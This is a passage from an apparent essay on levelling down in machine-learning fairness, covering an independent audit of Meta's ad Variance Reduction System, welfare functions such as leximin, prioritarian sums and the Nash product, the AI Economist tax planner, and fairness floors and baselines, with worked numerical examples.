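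Chen and colleagues present this as contrary to earlier findings, but Zietlow and colleagues' theory predicts much of it. Tables like these are noisy and a classifier rarely fits them perfectly, so errors appear during training and a method can shift them between groups. The two studies also measure different things. Chen and colleagues count a benefit when a group gets more positive decisions or higher recall, and a classifier can increase both just by making more positive decisions. Zietlow and colleagues looked mainly at accuracy, which falls when positive decisions are wrong.

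To avoid the loss to privileged groups, Chen and colleagues applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged groups. The disadvantaged groups still gained, the privileged groups kept what they had, and accuracy stayed about the same. The overall share of positive decisions was only 0.01 higher on average than when the method was applied to everybody. They call the study preliminary. The approach also assumes that someone can provide the extra positive decisions, which a bank with a fixed amount to lend might not be able to do.

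Some methods also level down on tabular data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined adjusting decision thresholds to achieve equalised odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served subgroup, and by a similar amount in every subgroup. The first two figures alone wouldn't prove that every subgroup lost accuracy, because the worst-served subgroup may not be the same one before and after the change. The paper attributes the losses to the limitation that Weerts and colleagues described, that new thresholds can't improve the classifier for its weakest group.

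Combining fairness methods may help. *FairSelect* (2026) tested methods applied at several stages of building a model. Used alone, they improved the fairness measures in only a minority of runs, and many had no effect or widened the differences between subgroups. Some combinations made models much fairer with no loss of performance. Levelling down is a common risk with these methods, but it depends a good deal on the data, the classifier and what the researcher counts as a benefit.

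### The Meta settlement

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of a platform that had to show important advertisements equally to men and women, while other advertisers competed more strongly for women's attention. When that competition was strong enough, the cheapest way for the platform to comply was to show the important advertisements to fewer men and to no more women than before.

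In 2022 Meta and the US Department of Justice settled a case about discrimination in housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build its Variance Reduction System, and later extended it voluntarily to advertisements for jobs and credit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran what they describe as the first fully independent test of the system.

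The settlement compares two shares for each group *g*. The eligible share *e* starts from the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta. It is the group's share of all the advertisements that these users saw in the previous thirty days. The delivered share *d* is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. The settlement then defines

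$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g-d_g|$$

If the eligible share is half men and half women, and Meta shows 40 per cent of an advertisement's impressions to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is 0.1, or 10 per cent. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to reach zero. This measure differs from the variance of wellbeing levels, which squares the distances. Meta must keep racial variance below 10 per cent for 81 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, and gender variance below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of them.

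The formula uses only shares, so its result, like the Gini coefficient, does not depend on scale. Showing an advertisement a tenth as often, in the same proportions, leaves the variance unchanged. The formula also counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance by gender is zero.

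The targets leave another loophole because they count each advertisement once, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues estimated its possible effect using a sample of about 32,900 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions. If a platform excluded the largest 19 per cent of these advertisements from the system, 78.9 per cent of the impressions would go uncorrected. The researchers say the settlement permits this, but they don't claim that Meta does it.

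### How the system changes bids

Whenever a user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want that user's attention. It scores each advertisement as

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Most advertisers only set a budget and let Meta choose the bids.

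The Variance Reduction System periodically measures how far the delivered shares are from the eligible shares. It then multiplies bids by a number that raises them for users the advertisement has been missing or lowers them for users who have seen too much of it. The software that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, for which Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes. It doesn't receive any individual's race or gender. Advertisers never learn how the system changed their bids.

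The settlement does not require the total number of people reached to stay the same. A higher bid can use up the budget on more expensive impressions, and a lower bid can lose cheap ones, so a fixed budget may well reach fewer people.

### Results from 36 pairs of campaigns

Imana and colleagues could not inspect Meta's software, so they bought the same advertisement twice, once with the system on and once with it off. They switched it on by declaring the advertisement to be about housing. The six advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ran in three random samples of North Carolina voters, with separate tests for race and gender, making 36 pairs. Each campaign ran for 24 hours on a budget of 20 dollars.

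The system did what the settlement required. It reduced racial variance from above 10 per cent to below 10 per cent in all 18 tests, and to below 5 per cent in 15 of them. Gender variance was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 tests, so there was less to correct.

But across all the pairs, the system reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the average cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02 per cent. Those figures alone don't establish levelling down. Transfer also has a lower total than the Status quo, and reaching a hundred fewer people might be acceptable if the group that had been missing out gained. We can only tell whether it gained by counting the people reached in each group separately.

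The audit gives those counts for the hair-product advertisement, which Meta's software tended to show to Black women. In four of the six comparisons, both groups lost exposure when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost heavily and the other did not gain by a similar amount. The usual result for this advertisement was therefore a smaller audience in both groups, with more equal shares.

The voluntary version had a much smaller effect. When the researchers declared the hair-product advertisement to be about jobs or credit, Black users received 55 to 60 per cent of the impressions. They received about 43 per cent under the housing label and 60 to 65 per cent with the system off.

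### Limits of the audit

The researchers did not run real housing advertisements, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them and might have rejected undeclared copies. They labelled other advertisements as housing instead, and Meta's software might treat real housing advertisements differently. The evidence that both groups lost comes from six comparisons using a single product unrelated to housing, jobs or loans, with 20 dollars spent on each campaign.

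Meta doesn't report the race of the people it reaches, so for the racial tests the researchers inferred race from each recipient's region, including only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. Earlier researchers had repeated such tests with the regions swapped to check that location was not causing the result. Imana and colleagues skipped this step to save money, since the swap had made little difference before. They also showed the two copies of each advertisement to separate audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other. Part of the difference in any single pair may therefore come from what other advertisers were doing.

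The eligible shares are another weak point, because only Meta knows them. The researchers estimated them from the average results of the campaigns with the system on. This assumes that the system works, and almost guarantees that those campaigns look close to the target. But the researchers also checked how many of the people on their lists Meta could match to an account. Black users made up 43 per cent of the matches, against an estimated eligible share of 42 per cent, and the figures for gender agreed too. That makes the fall in variance fairly believable. The figures for reach and cost don't depend on the estimate. Imana and colleagues have since corrected an error in the reach and cost figures for men, but they say it does not affect their conclusions.

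### Splitting the budget

The audit also tests a simpler way to reach a balanced audience. The researchers compared one 20-dollar campaign using the Variance Reduction System with four five-dollar campaigns aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They made 36 such comparisons with the same six advertisements. For Black, white, male and female users alike, the split budget reached more people than Meta's system in the vast majority of comparisons, at a lower cost per person.

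So a fairer audience didn't have to cost as much as it did under Meta's system. The two approaches apply equality at different stages. Splitting the budget equalises the money spent on each group, then lets Meta reach as many people as it can with each share. No group's campaign can improve its score by reaching fewer people, so there is no incentive to level down.

Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal audiences, since some groups cost more to reach, and Imana and colleagues don't offer it as a final solution. Many advertisers also don't know the race or gender of their audience, though Meta could divide the budget for them using the estimates it already makes. The comparison is only with Meta's system, so it doesn't show whether every group would be better off than if Meta had left the advertisement alone.

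### Parity as a duty

A defender of parity can treat equal error rates as a deontic requirement, a rule about how a hospital or a bank should treat people, without claiming that withdrawing ten patients' flags makes the outcome better in any way. On this view, unequal recall is unjust because the hospital chose a classifier that serves one group less well than another.

The reading suits classifiers rather well because a classifier, unlike Parfit's gust of wind, is always chosen by someone who could have chosen another.

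It also gives the defender a reply to a popular test of fairness, in which a person chooses between outcomes without knowing which group they belong to. In the cancer example, that person would prefer recall of 75 per cent for Group A and 45 per cent for Group B to recall of 45 per cent for both, since the first is better for Group A and no worse for Group B. The defender can agree that this is the better choice for that person and still think that Group B has a legitimate complaint.

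Whether levelling down is a remedy depends on the complaint. If the developers collected too little data on Group B, they can correct that by collecting more, but not by missing more cancers in Group A. If the complaint is that a public hospital gives one group a better service, withdrawing that service can remove the injury. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of remedy in *Heckler v. Mathews*. If the disease produces fewer detectable signs in Group B and no developer could have done better, a strict deontic egalitarian has no injustice to remedy.

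O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism don't fit neatly into either the telic or the deontic category. He thinks we need to explain the different ways inequality can be bad before we can say where equality should apply. This is useful advice for anyone choosing a fairness measure, since unequal error rates look the same whatever caused them.

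Defenders of the deontic reading don't have to say that six missed cancers are good in any respect. But the software enforces the same constraint whatever the reason for it, so the same six people go undiagnosed. Anyone who wants to keep the constraint needs a justice claim strong enough to outweigh those missed diagnoses, along with figures on who was made worse off and by how much. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that research on fair machine learning doesn't currently do the measurement or reporting that such a justification would require.

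## Welfare functions that never reward a loss

An optimiser can satisfy a parity constraint by leaving cancers undiagnosed, because the constraint only compares groups with each other. A welfare function instead combines everyone's wellbeing into one score for the outcome. The function is monotone if the score never falls when someone gains and nobody loses. Levelling down is the reverse of such a change, so it can't raise the score of a monotone function.

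Monotone functions needn't be fair. The total of everyone's wellbeing is monotone, and so is a function that counts only A's wellbeing. To favour the worse-off, a function also needs something like the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. Several well-known welfare functions meet both requirements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a stricter condition called Strong Pareto, which requires the score to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. A function that meets this condition always picks a Pareto efficient outcome. In the three-person example only Growth and Transfer are efficient, so Levelled and Ruin drop out and the functions can disagree only about those two. Here *u* stands for a person's wellbeing, and lower is better in the last two columns:

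| Option | Levels | Lowest level | Product | Mean × (1 − Gini) | Sum of 1/*u*² | Sum of 1/*u*³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10, 8, 2 | 2 | 160 | 4.9 | 0.276 | 0.128 |
| Transfer | 7, 6, 5 | 5 | 210 | 5.6 | 0.088 | 0.0155 |
| Growth | 20, 12, 4 | 4 | 960 | 8.4 | 0.072 | 0.0163 |
| Levelled | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| Ruin | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |

### Maximin and leximin

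Maximin scores an outcome by its lowest level alone:

$$W=\min_i u_i$$

It picks Transfer, where C has 5 instead of 4. It never rewards a loss to the best-off person, but it doesn't penalise one either. If C's illness rules out anything above 2, Status quo and Levelled tie, so an optimiser has no reason to keep A and B from falling to 2 if letting them fall saves a little effort.

Leximin, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. It also picks Transfer, but it ranks the Status quo above Levelled and satisfies Strong Pareto.

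Under both rules, even the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to everyone else. An option with all three people at 2.01 would beat the Status quo, although A and B would lose nearly 14 points between them and C would gain only 0.01. If Growth gave A 2,000 points, B 1,200 and C 4.99, Transfer would still rank first under both rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists leximin as violating Continuity, the condition that a small enough change in people's levels shouldn't reverse the ranking of two outcomes. This matters for software that has to estimate wellbeing. In the example with 2,000 points, overestimating C's level by 0.02 would reverse the choice, and thousands of points for A and B would depend on the error.

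### The prioritarian sum

Parfit's priority view leads to a less extreme function. It transforms each person's wellbeing and adds up the results:

$$W=\sum_i g(u_i)$$

The function *g* must be strictly increasing, so that every gain counts, and strictly concave, so that each further point for the same person counts for less than the last. One of many suitable families is *g*(*u*) = −1/*u*ᵖ, for positive levels of wellbeing. Maximising the sum of *g*(*u*) is then the same as minimising the sum of 1/*u*ᵖ.

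With *p* = 2, a small gain for someone at 2 counts 125 times as much as the same gain for someone at 10. Even with this strong priority for the worse off, the optimiser picks Growth, because under Transfer C would gain only one more point while A and B would have 19 fewer. With *p* = 3, the ratio is 625 and the optimiser picks Transfer. Its choice switches when *p* is about 2.8. As *p* grows, its choices approach those of maximin.

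The main weakness here is that the priority view doesn't determine *p*. Two people who both accept the view can choose differently between Growth and Transfer, and I don't see what evidence would settle their disagreement. But a mistake about *p* is less dangerous than a mistake about the weight a pluralist egalitarian gives to inequality. If that weight is too high, the optimiser chooses Levelled, which it wouldn't do under any value of *p*.

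These functions are closely related to the Atkinson index. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* writes both the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index in the form

$$I=\frac{\mu-a}{\mu}$$

where *μ* is the mean and *a* can serve as a welfare function. So the mean multiplied by one minus the index gives back *a*. For the Atkinson index, *a* is the equally distributed equivalent, which *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* defines as the level that would produce the same welfare if everyone had it. With *p* = 2, Growth is as good as everyone having about 6.5 and Transfer is as good as everyone having about 5.8. With *p* = 3, the figure for Growth falls to about 5.7 and the figure for Transfer stays at about 5.8.

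The two values of *p* correspond to *e* = 3 and *e* = 4 in the index. With *e* this high, minimising the index alone would penalise most people's gains. But the mean multiplied by one minus the index never falls when someone gains, however high *e* is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that every prioritarian ranking is equivalent to one based on total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality. A prioritarian and a moderate egalitarian could therefore write programs that make identical choices and still disagree about why those choices are right. According to *Prioritarianism* (2014), Persson argues that levelling down is also better in one respect on the priority view, because it raises the average moral value of a unit of benefit. If *g* is the square root, a point of wellbeing is worth 0.37 on average in the Status quo and 0.71 in Levelled, but the total score still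 falls from 7.4 to 4.2.

### The Nash product

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's levels together:

$$W=\prod_i u_i$$

It gives Growth 960 and Transfer 210. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this is also a prioritarian function, with *g*(*u*) = ln *u*, as long as every level is positive. It gives less priority to the worse off than the examples above do. A small gain for someone at 2 counts five times as much as the same gain for someone at 10.

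The product responds to proportional changes, so doubling one person's level and halving another's leaves it unchanged. If the optimiser could replace Growth with (41, 12, 2), the product would rise from 960 to 984. C would lose half of an already low level so that A, who was far ahead, could gain 21 points.

Yet when one person is at exactly zero, the product is zero whatever happens to the others. In that special case (100, 100, 0) scores the same as (0, 0, 0), so the product, like maximin, does not count A's and B's losses as making the outcome worse.

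### Sen's function

Sen also proposed multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient:

$$W=\mu(1-G)$$

This picks Growth, with 8.4 against 5.6 for Transfer. It may seem surprising that it is monotone, since the Gini coefficient rises when the best-off person gains. But the mean rises by enough to compensate. With three people, the formula simplifies to

$$W=\frac{5\,u_{\text{lowest}}+3\,u_{\text{middle}}+u_{\text{highest}}}{9}$$

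All the weights are positive, so every gain raises the score. The function also equals average wellbeing minus a penalty for the gaps between people. For *n* people, it is (*T* − *D*/*n*)/*n*, where *T* is total wellbeing and *D* is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. The gaps have a weight of 1/*n*, slightly below Gustafsson's limit of 1/(*n* − 1), above which levelling down can improve the score.

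Because the weights depend on rank, C's points count five times as much as A's whether C is slightly behind or nearly destitute. An outcome of (30, 30, 0) scores 13.3, well above Growth, so the optimiser would take everything C has unless a separate rule protected C. The Nash product scores that outcome at zero.

Weights that depend on rank also make the value of a change depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose two people each have 5, and a change would leave one with 4 and the other with 7. Sen's function ranks the change as worse if a third person has 1 but as better if that person has 20, even though the third person's level stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name Separability for the condition that rules this out. It reports that a ranking based only on people's wellbeing, without regard to their identity, must be prioritarian if it satisfies Strong Pareto,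 the transfer principle, Continuity and Separability.

Some philosophers accept weighting people by rank. Buchak argues in *Relative Priority* that the good of the relatively worse-off matters more because they are relatively worse off, even though neither inequality nor being worse off than others is bad in itself. But the function gives C little protection if it allows C's last points to be taken.

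### The zero point and comparisons between people

These functions need different amounts of information about wellbeing. Maximin and leximin use only the order of who is worse off than whom, so squaring every positive level would leave their choices unchanged. Sen's function also uses the sizes of the differences, but it doesn't matter where zero is, because adding ten points to every level adds ten to every option's score without changing their order.

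Where we set zero on the wellbeing scale can determine which option a prioritarian function picks. Minimising the sum of 1/*u*³ picks Transfer, but if we add one point to every level in the example, the same formula picks Growth, even though nobody's life has changed. Money and apples have a natural zero. It is much less clear what zero wellbeing is, and a designer could easily set it without realising that it matters.

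Moving zero can cause a worse problem for the Nash product. Suppose 4 on the original scale counts as zero. Growth becomes (16, 8, 0) and scores zero, while Transfer becomes (3, 2, 1) and scores 6. A third option, with original levels of (14, 2, 2), becomes (10, −2, −2) and scores 40, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If the two worst-off people each lose another point, the product rises to 90. The Nash product is monotone only when all levels are zero or above, so a program that uses it has to reject negative levels or handle them separately.

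How we compare welfare between people can also change the result. Suppose C describes hardship stoically, and we should double all of C's figures to match A's and B's scale. Transfer becomes (7, 6, 10) and Growth becomes (20, 12, 8). Growth is now best under both maximin and the sum of 1/*u*³. The Nash product is less sensitive to this kind of error, because doubling C's figures doubles every option's score, but it still needs a meaningful zero for each person.

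### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a study led by a team at Salesforce, used an objective very similar to Sen's to train software that sets taxes. In its simulation, four agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The least skilled agent earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. Each agent learns by trial and error to earn coins without working too hard. A planner, which also learns, sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents.

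The planner's objective was total coins multiplied by a measure of equality:

$$W=\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\sum_i x_i$$

Here *N* is the number of agents and *xᵢ* is the number of coins that agent *i* has after tax. In their results, Zheng and colleagues describe equality simply as one minus the Gini coefficient, but their definition includes the factor *N*/(*N* − 1), which makes equality exactly zero when one agent owns everything. The factor also affects how much the richest agent counts. If we substitute the formula for the Gini coefficient, the objective becomes

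$$W=\sum_i x_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

Suppose we rank the agents from poorest (1) to richest (*N*) and give one more coin to the agent in position *i*. The total rises by 1. The coin widens the gaps with the *i* − 1 poorer agents and narrows the gaps with the *N* − *i* richer ones. Its value to the planner is therefore

$$1-\frac{(i-1)-(N-i)}{N-1}=\frac{2(N-i)}{N-1}$$

With four agents, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so an extra coin for the richest agent adds nothing to the score. The penalty on gaps is exactly at Gustafsson's limit, where levelling down the best-off person neither raises nor lowers the score. In the three-person example, (10, 8, 2) and (8, 8, 2) both score 12.

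The planner couldn't destroy coins, but it could set taxes that discouraged work. If the richest agent earns another coin and pays 30 per cent tax on it, the 0.7 that it keeps has no weight in the score. The other 0.3 is shared equally, and since the average weight is 1, it adds 0.3 to the score. So the planner values the richest agent's extra earnings only at the tax rate, apart from any effect on other agents' incomes.

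In *The AI Economist*, a revised version of the paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) found that when the tax rate rose in a bracket that only the most skilled agent reached, that agent bought fewer resources. Prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. The planner therefore had a reason to avoid discouraging the most skilled agent too much, even though that agent's after-tax coins counted for little or nothing.

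In the 2020 experiment, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered total income by 11 per cent compared with an economy without taxes. The less skilled agents had more coins than under any of the other tax systems, so the result resembled Transfer, not Levelled. The product of equality and income was 16 per cent higher than under a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

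The planner could also have chosen perfect equality. Zheng and colleagues tried complete redistribution, which made incomes equal but productivity very low, and scored much worse. An optimiser told only to minimise the Gini coefficient would have chosen complete redistribution.

In their 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues report that the planner beat the Saez formula by more than 12 per cent with four agents and 8.6 per cent with ten. They also gave the formula a better chance by trying many values for its estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax and using the one that worked best. That value was about 3, whereas an ordinary statistical estimate would have been about 0.87. This tuning may partly explain the smaller lead. In a simpler economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula.

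The objective counts coins but not effort, so it would improve if the poorest agent worked twice as hard for one more coin. The 2021 paper also tested an objective that does count effort, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian. It averages the agents' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of the agent's income. As written, this objective can fail the best-off test, because a gain for a rich agent also reduces the weight on that agent's high utility. With two agents and equal disutility from effort, raising the richer one from 100 coins to 200 while the other stays at 10 lowers the score by about 0.1. So this objective can reward levelling down if the software updates the weights as the agents earn, whereas the objective that multiplies equality by income never does.

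Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax policy on people who earned real money through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula. That is encouraging, but they say in the 2021 paper that the results are not ready for use as real-world policy.

Researchers have continued this work with other kinds of simulated taxpayers. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses agents based on large language models to imitate how people respond to tax changes. *LLM Economist* (2025) and *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) also cite the AI Economist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such systems are hard to train because the agents face a new problem whenever the planner learns, and vice versa. Researchers still have to choose a welfare function before training starts.

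### The worst-off group or the gap

The choice between an inequality measure and a welfare function also arises when a lender decides whom to accept. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare the two using a lender that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lender's loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness}$$

The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1. In the experiments, each group's loss is its rejection rate. An egalitarian lender measures unfairness as the gap between the two groups' losses, while a Rawlsian lender measures it as the loss of the worse-off group, which is maximin applied to groups.

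Valdrighi and colleagues prove that raising *λ* never makes a Rawlsian lender accept a smaller share of either group. Rejecting more people from the better-served group wouldn't help the worse-served one, so the lender would lose money without improving its fairness score. The same rejections would improve an egalitarian lender's score, because they narrow the gap between the groups.

They tested this on US credit scores, with 500,000 simulated white and Black applicants. A default cost the lender 5 and a repaid loan earned it 1, so it broke even on an applicant with a five-in-six chance of repaying. Both lenders lowered the score they required from Black applicants as *λ* rose. The Rawlsian lender kept the requirement for white applicants at about 600, while the egalitarian lender raised it to 700 when *λ* was near 0.4. Both could lend without limit, so when the egalitarian lender refused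 a white applicant with a score of 650, it didn't free a loan for anyone else. With a fixed budget, even a Rawlsian lender might have to refuse some white applicants to accept more Black ones.

The study then looked at what happened when applicants came back. A repaid loan raised a person's score by 75 points, a default lowered it by 150 and a refusal lowered it by 50. For the Rawlsian lender, every *λ* below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher value did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group and strictly better for one of them. Black applicants just below the original requirement often repaid and became more profitable customers. At a *λ* of about 0.19, the score required of Black applicants had fallen from about 655 to 580. The egalitarian lender did best financially at *λ* = 0, since white applicants made up 88 per cent of the data and turning good ones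 away cost more than the lender gained elsewhere.

These figures depend on the assumed effects of a loan. The range of poor choices ended at 0.09 when repayment raised scores by 37.5 points, and at 0.27 when it raised them by 150. The model covers only one round of changes. Valdrighi and colleagues also note that the law may forbid separate requirements for each group.

Applicants can fare badly even when few are refused. With the original figures, an applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying loses 15 points on average by taking a loan. That is better than losing 50 points after a refusal, but the comparison depends on how harmful refusals really are. In another test, only defaults lowered scores, while refusals and repayments left them unchanged. As the Rawlsian lender accepted more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell. If the lender's loss measured the accuracy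 of its decisions, that loss also fell, because people who had defaulted became easier to refuse correctly. The lender's objective counted every acceptance as a benefit to the applicant, even when the loan left them worse off.

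## Floors, baselines and efficiency constraints

A welfare function replaces the goal of equality with a different score. A designer who wants to keep equality as the goal can instead remove bad options from the feasible set before the optimiser compares the gaps between people. A floor excludes any option that leaves someone below a set level, and a no-harm baseline excludes any option that leaves someone worse off than in a reference outcome. The designer can also require the optimiser to pick a Pareto efficient option.

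### The rules applied to three people

The table shows what an optimiser that minimises the largest gap does under each rule. In the last column, C's illness prevents C from rising above 2, so only Status quo, Levelled and Ruin are feasible.

| Rule | Options left | Choice | Choice if C cannot rise above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has at least 2 | Status quo, Transfer, Growth, Levelled | Levelled | Levelled |
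| Everyone has at least 4 | Transfer, Growth | Transfer | None available |
| Nobody falls below the Status quo | Status quo, Growth | Status quo | Status quo |
| Only Pareto efficient options | Transfer, Growth | Transfer | Status quo |

A floor of 2 doesn't rule out Levelled, which meets it exactly. Any floor above 2 and up to 5 produces Transfer, and a floor above 5 leaves no options. So the designer has to know roughly how well C could live. Lowering an impossible floor until some option meets it is an obvious fallback, but a dangerous one, because if C can't rise above 2, the software would lower the floor from 4 to 2 and then choose Levelled.

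The no-harm rule completely prevents levelling down, but it also forbids all redistribution, since any redistribution takes something from A or B. It protects their points however they got them. The optimiser even rejects Growth, which benefits all three people, because Growth widens the gap from 8 to 16. A designer could soften the rule and let each person lose up to 30 per cent of their current level. That would allow Transfer and rule out Levelled, though someone would have to justify that figure.

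The efficiency rule does best in this table, but like the deontic constraint that lets a gap close only if the worse-off gain, it permits large losses for a small benefit. If the optimiser could also reach (5.1, 5.1, 5.1), it would choose that over Transfer. A would lose 1.9 points and B would lose 0.9 so that C could gain 0.1.

### Minimum rate constraints

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose floors for classifiers, called minimum rate constraints, which require a rate such as recall or the share of positive decisions to reach a set level in every group. The developer then looks for the most accurate classifier that complies. Because the objective is now accuracy rather than equality, a floor that is too low has no effect. In the three-person example, where the objective was equality, such a floor let the optimiser choose Levelled. Unlike parity, a floor doesn't reward a developer for lowering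 the better-served group's rate.

In the cancer example, recall was 75 per cent in Group A and 45 per cent in Group B. With a floor of 70 per cent, the hospital would keep all its flags in Group A and also flag the fifty people in Group B with a 10 per cent risk, which would find five more cancers. To meet a floor of 75 per cent, the hospital would have to find one more cancer among the 940 people whose risk is below 1 per cent, which would mean flagging about 157 of them on average.

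Mittelstadt and colleagues tested their constraint on the Adult income data. They varied the decision threshold separately for each group to produce many classifiers, then discarded any that was both less accurate and less fair than another.

In their first example, they measured fairness by demographic parity. As the gap between the groups narrowed, the advantaged group's share of positive decisions kept falling, until a fully equal classifier gave everyone the same decision. They then replaced parity with a rising floor on each group's share of positive decisions. The disadvantaged group's share rose until the groups were equal, and after that both shares rose together. High floors reduced accuracy because more than 75 per cent of the people in the data have the negative label, so a classifier that gives everyone a positive decision is right less than a quarter of the time.

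The second example used the true negative rate, the share of people without the condition whom the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Equalising this rate tended to lower it for the better-served group, though the results were noisy. A floor raised the lower rate until the two groups were nearly equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues say recall behaves similarly, but they had fewer than ten classifiers to compare because so few people in the data have a positive label.

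The charts of these results use the training data, since unseen data would have added more noise. They show which way each group's rate moves, but a lender or hospital couldn't use them to predict the size of the effect on new cases.

A further comparison divides the Adult data into men and women. The ordinary classifier gives women far fewer positive decisions. Standard demographic parity raises the women's rate and lowers the men's, and it is the only method compared that makes the classifier less accurate for men. A high floor raises the women's rate to the men's original rate. A lower floor raises it only as far as standard parity did, but leaves the men's rate unchanged. The lower floor is more accurate but leaves a gap between the two rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't say which floor is right, and argue that people should decide case by case, according to the harm involved.

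### Useless classifiers and limited places

A classifier that flags everyone meets any floor on recall, just as it satisfies equal opportunity. Developers normally avoid this because they are also optimising for accuracy, but a regulator who checked only the floor wouldn't notice the problem.

Adding a floor on the true negative rate closes this loophole. If a classifier ignores the evidence and flags a random share *q* of people, its recall is *q* and its true negative rate is 1 − *q*. The two rates add up to 1, so guessing can't meet floors that add up to more than 1. A classifier that uses the evidence may also be unable to meet two high floors. In Group B, recall of 70 per cent allows a true negative rate of about 95 per cent, but raising recall to 75 per cent lowers that rate to about 79 per cent.

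The choice of rate also depends on how errors affect people. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that when police use facial recognition to look for wanted people, a false positive can lead to an unjustified arrest. In that case, a floor under the share of positive decisions would harm the group it is meant to protect.

In medicine, Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling up produces more false alarms, and they want hospitals to spend more on following them up. Without the extra money, meeting a floor for one group can mean screening fewer people in another. Suppose a hospital can screen 55 people and must find at least 60 per cent of the cancers in each group. Group B needs 40 places, which leaves Group A with 15, five fewer than it had. The hospital then finds three fewer cancers in Group A and three more in Group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues would tolerate the loss in Group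 A because it is necessary to help Group B. But the hospital finds 24 cancers in total, and without the floor it could find 26 or 27 with the same number of places.

### Improvement on a baseline

A single floor also ignores the fact that some groups are harder to make predictions about. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, judge a model by how much of the possible improvement it delivers to each group. The baseline is usually a trivial predictor, such as one that predicts the average income for everybody. Let *E_g* be the model's expected error for group *g*, *B_g* the baseline's error for that group, and *M_g* the lowest error that any available model achieves for it. The group's relative improvement is then

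$$\rho_g=\frac{B_g-E_g}{B_g-M_g}$$

For each group, *ρ* is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a model achieves. It is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the group's own best model. Han and colleagues choose the model whose lowest *ρ* across groups is highest, which is maximin applied to these shares.

Their no-harm theorem is that no group has a higher error under the chosen model than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. This holds because the baseline scores 0 for every group, so the model with the highest minimum score across groups must score at least 0 for each of them. If the baseline isn't available, a group can end up worse off than under the baseline, unless some available model beats the baseline for every group.

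Han and colleagues tested the method on a 2018 survey of full-time workers in the United States. In North Dakota, age reduced the error in predicting income about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. An existing method, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best model, gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement. White workers got −74 per cent, so the model was worse for them than predicting the average. Maximising the lowest relative improvement instead gave both groups 57 per cent. Non-white workers lost part of their improvement but white workers gained, so the change is closer to Transfer than to Levelled.

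North Dakota is an extreme case. In 26 per cent of 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

In the three-person example, with the Status quo as the baseline, A, B and C can reach at most 20, 12 and 5 respectively. Growth gives A and B all of their possible improvement and C two-thirds, so this method chooses Growth. The gap-minimiser, with the same baseline as a constraint, stayed at the Status quo. A baseline therefore does more good when the objective rewards improvement than when it is to close the gap.

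The no-harm guarantee can be weak in practice because the usual baseline, a guess at the average, is poor. A group that today's model serves well could lose nearly all of that benefit and still do better than the baseline. Han and colleagues advise against using a model that already balances the groups as the baseline, because *ρ* would no longer measure how much there is to learn about each group. They allow an existing model that uses fewer facts about people.

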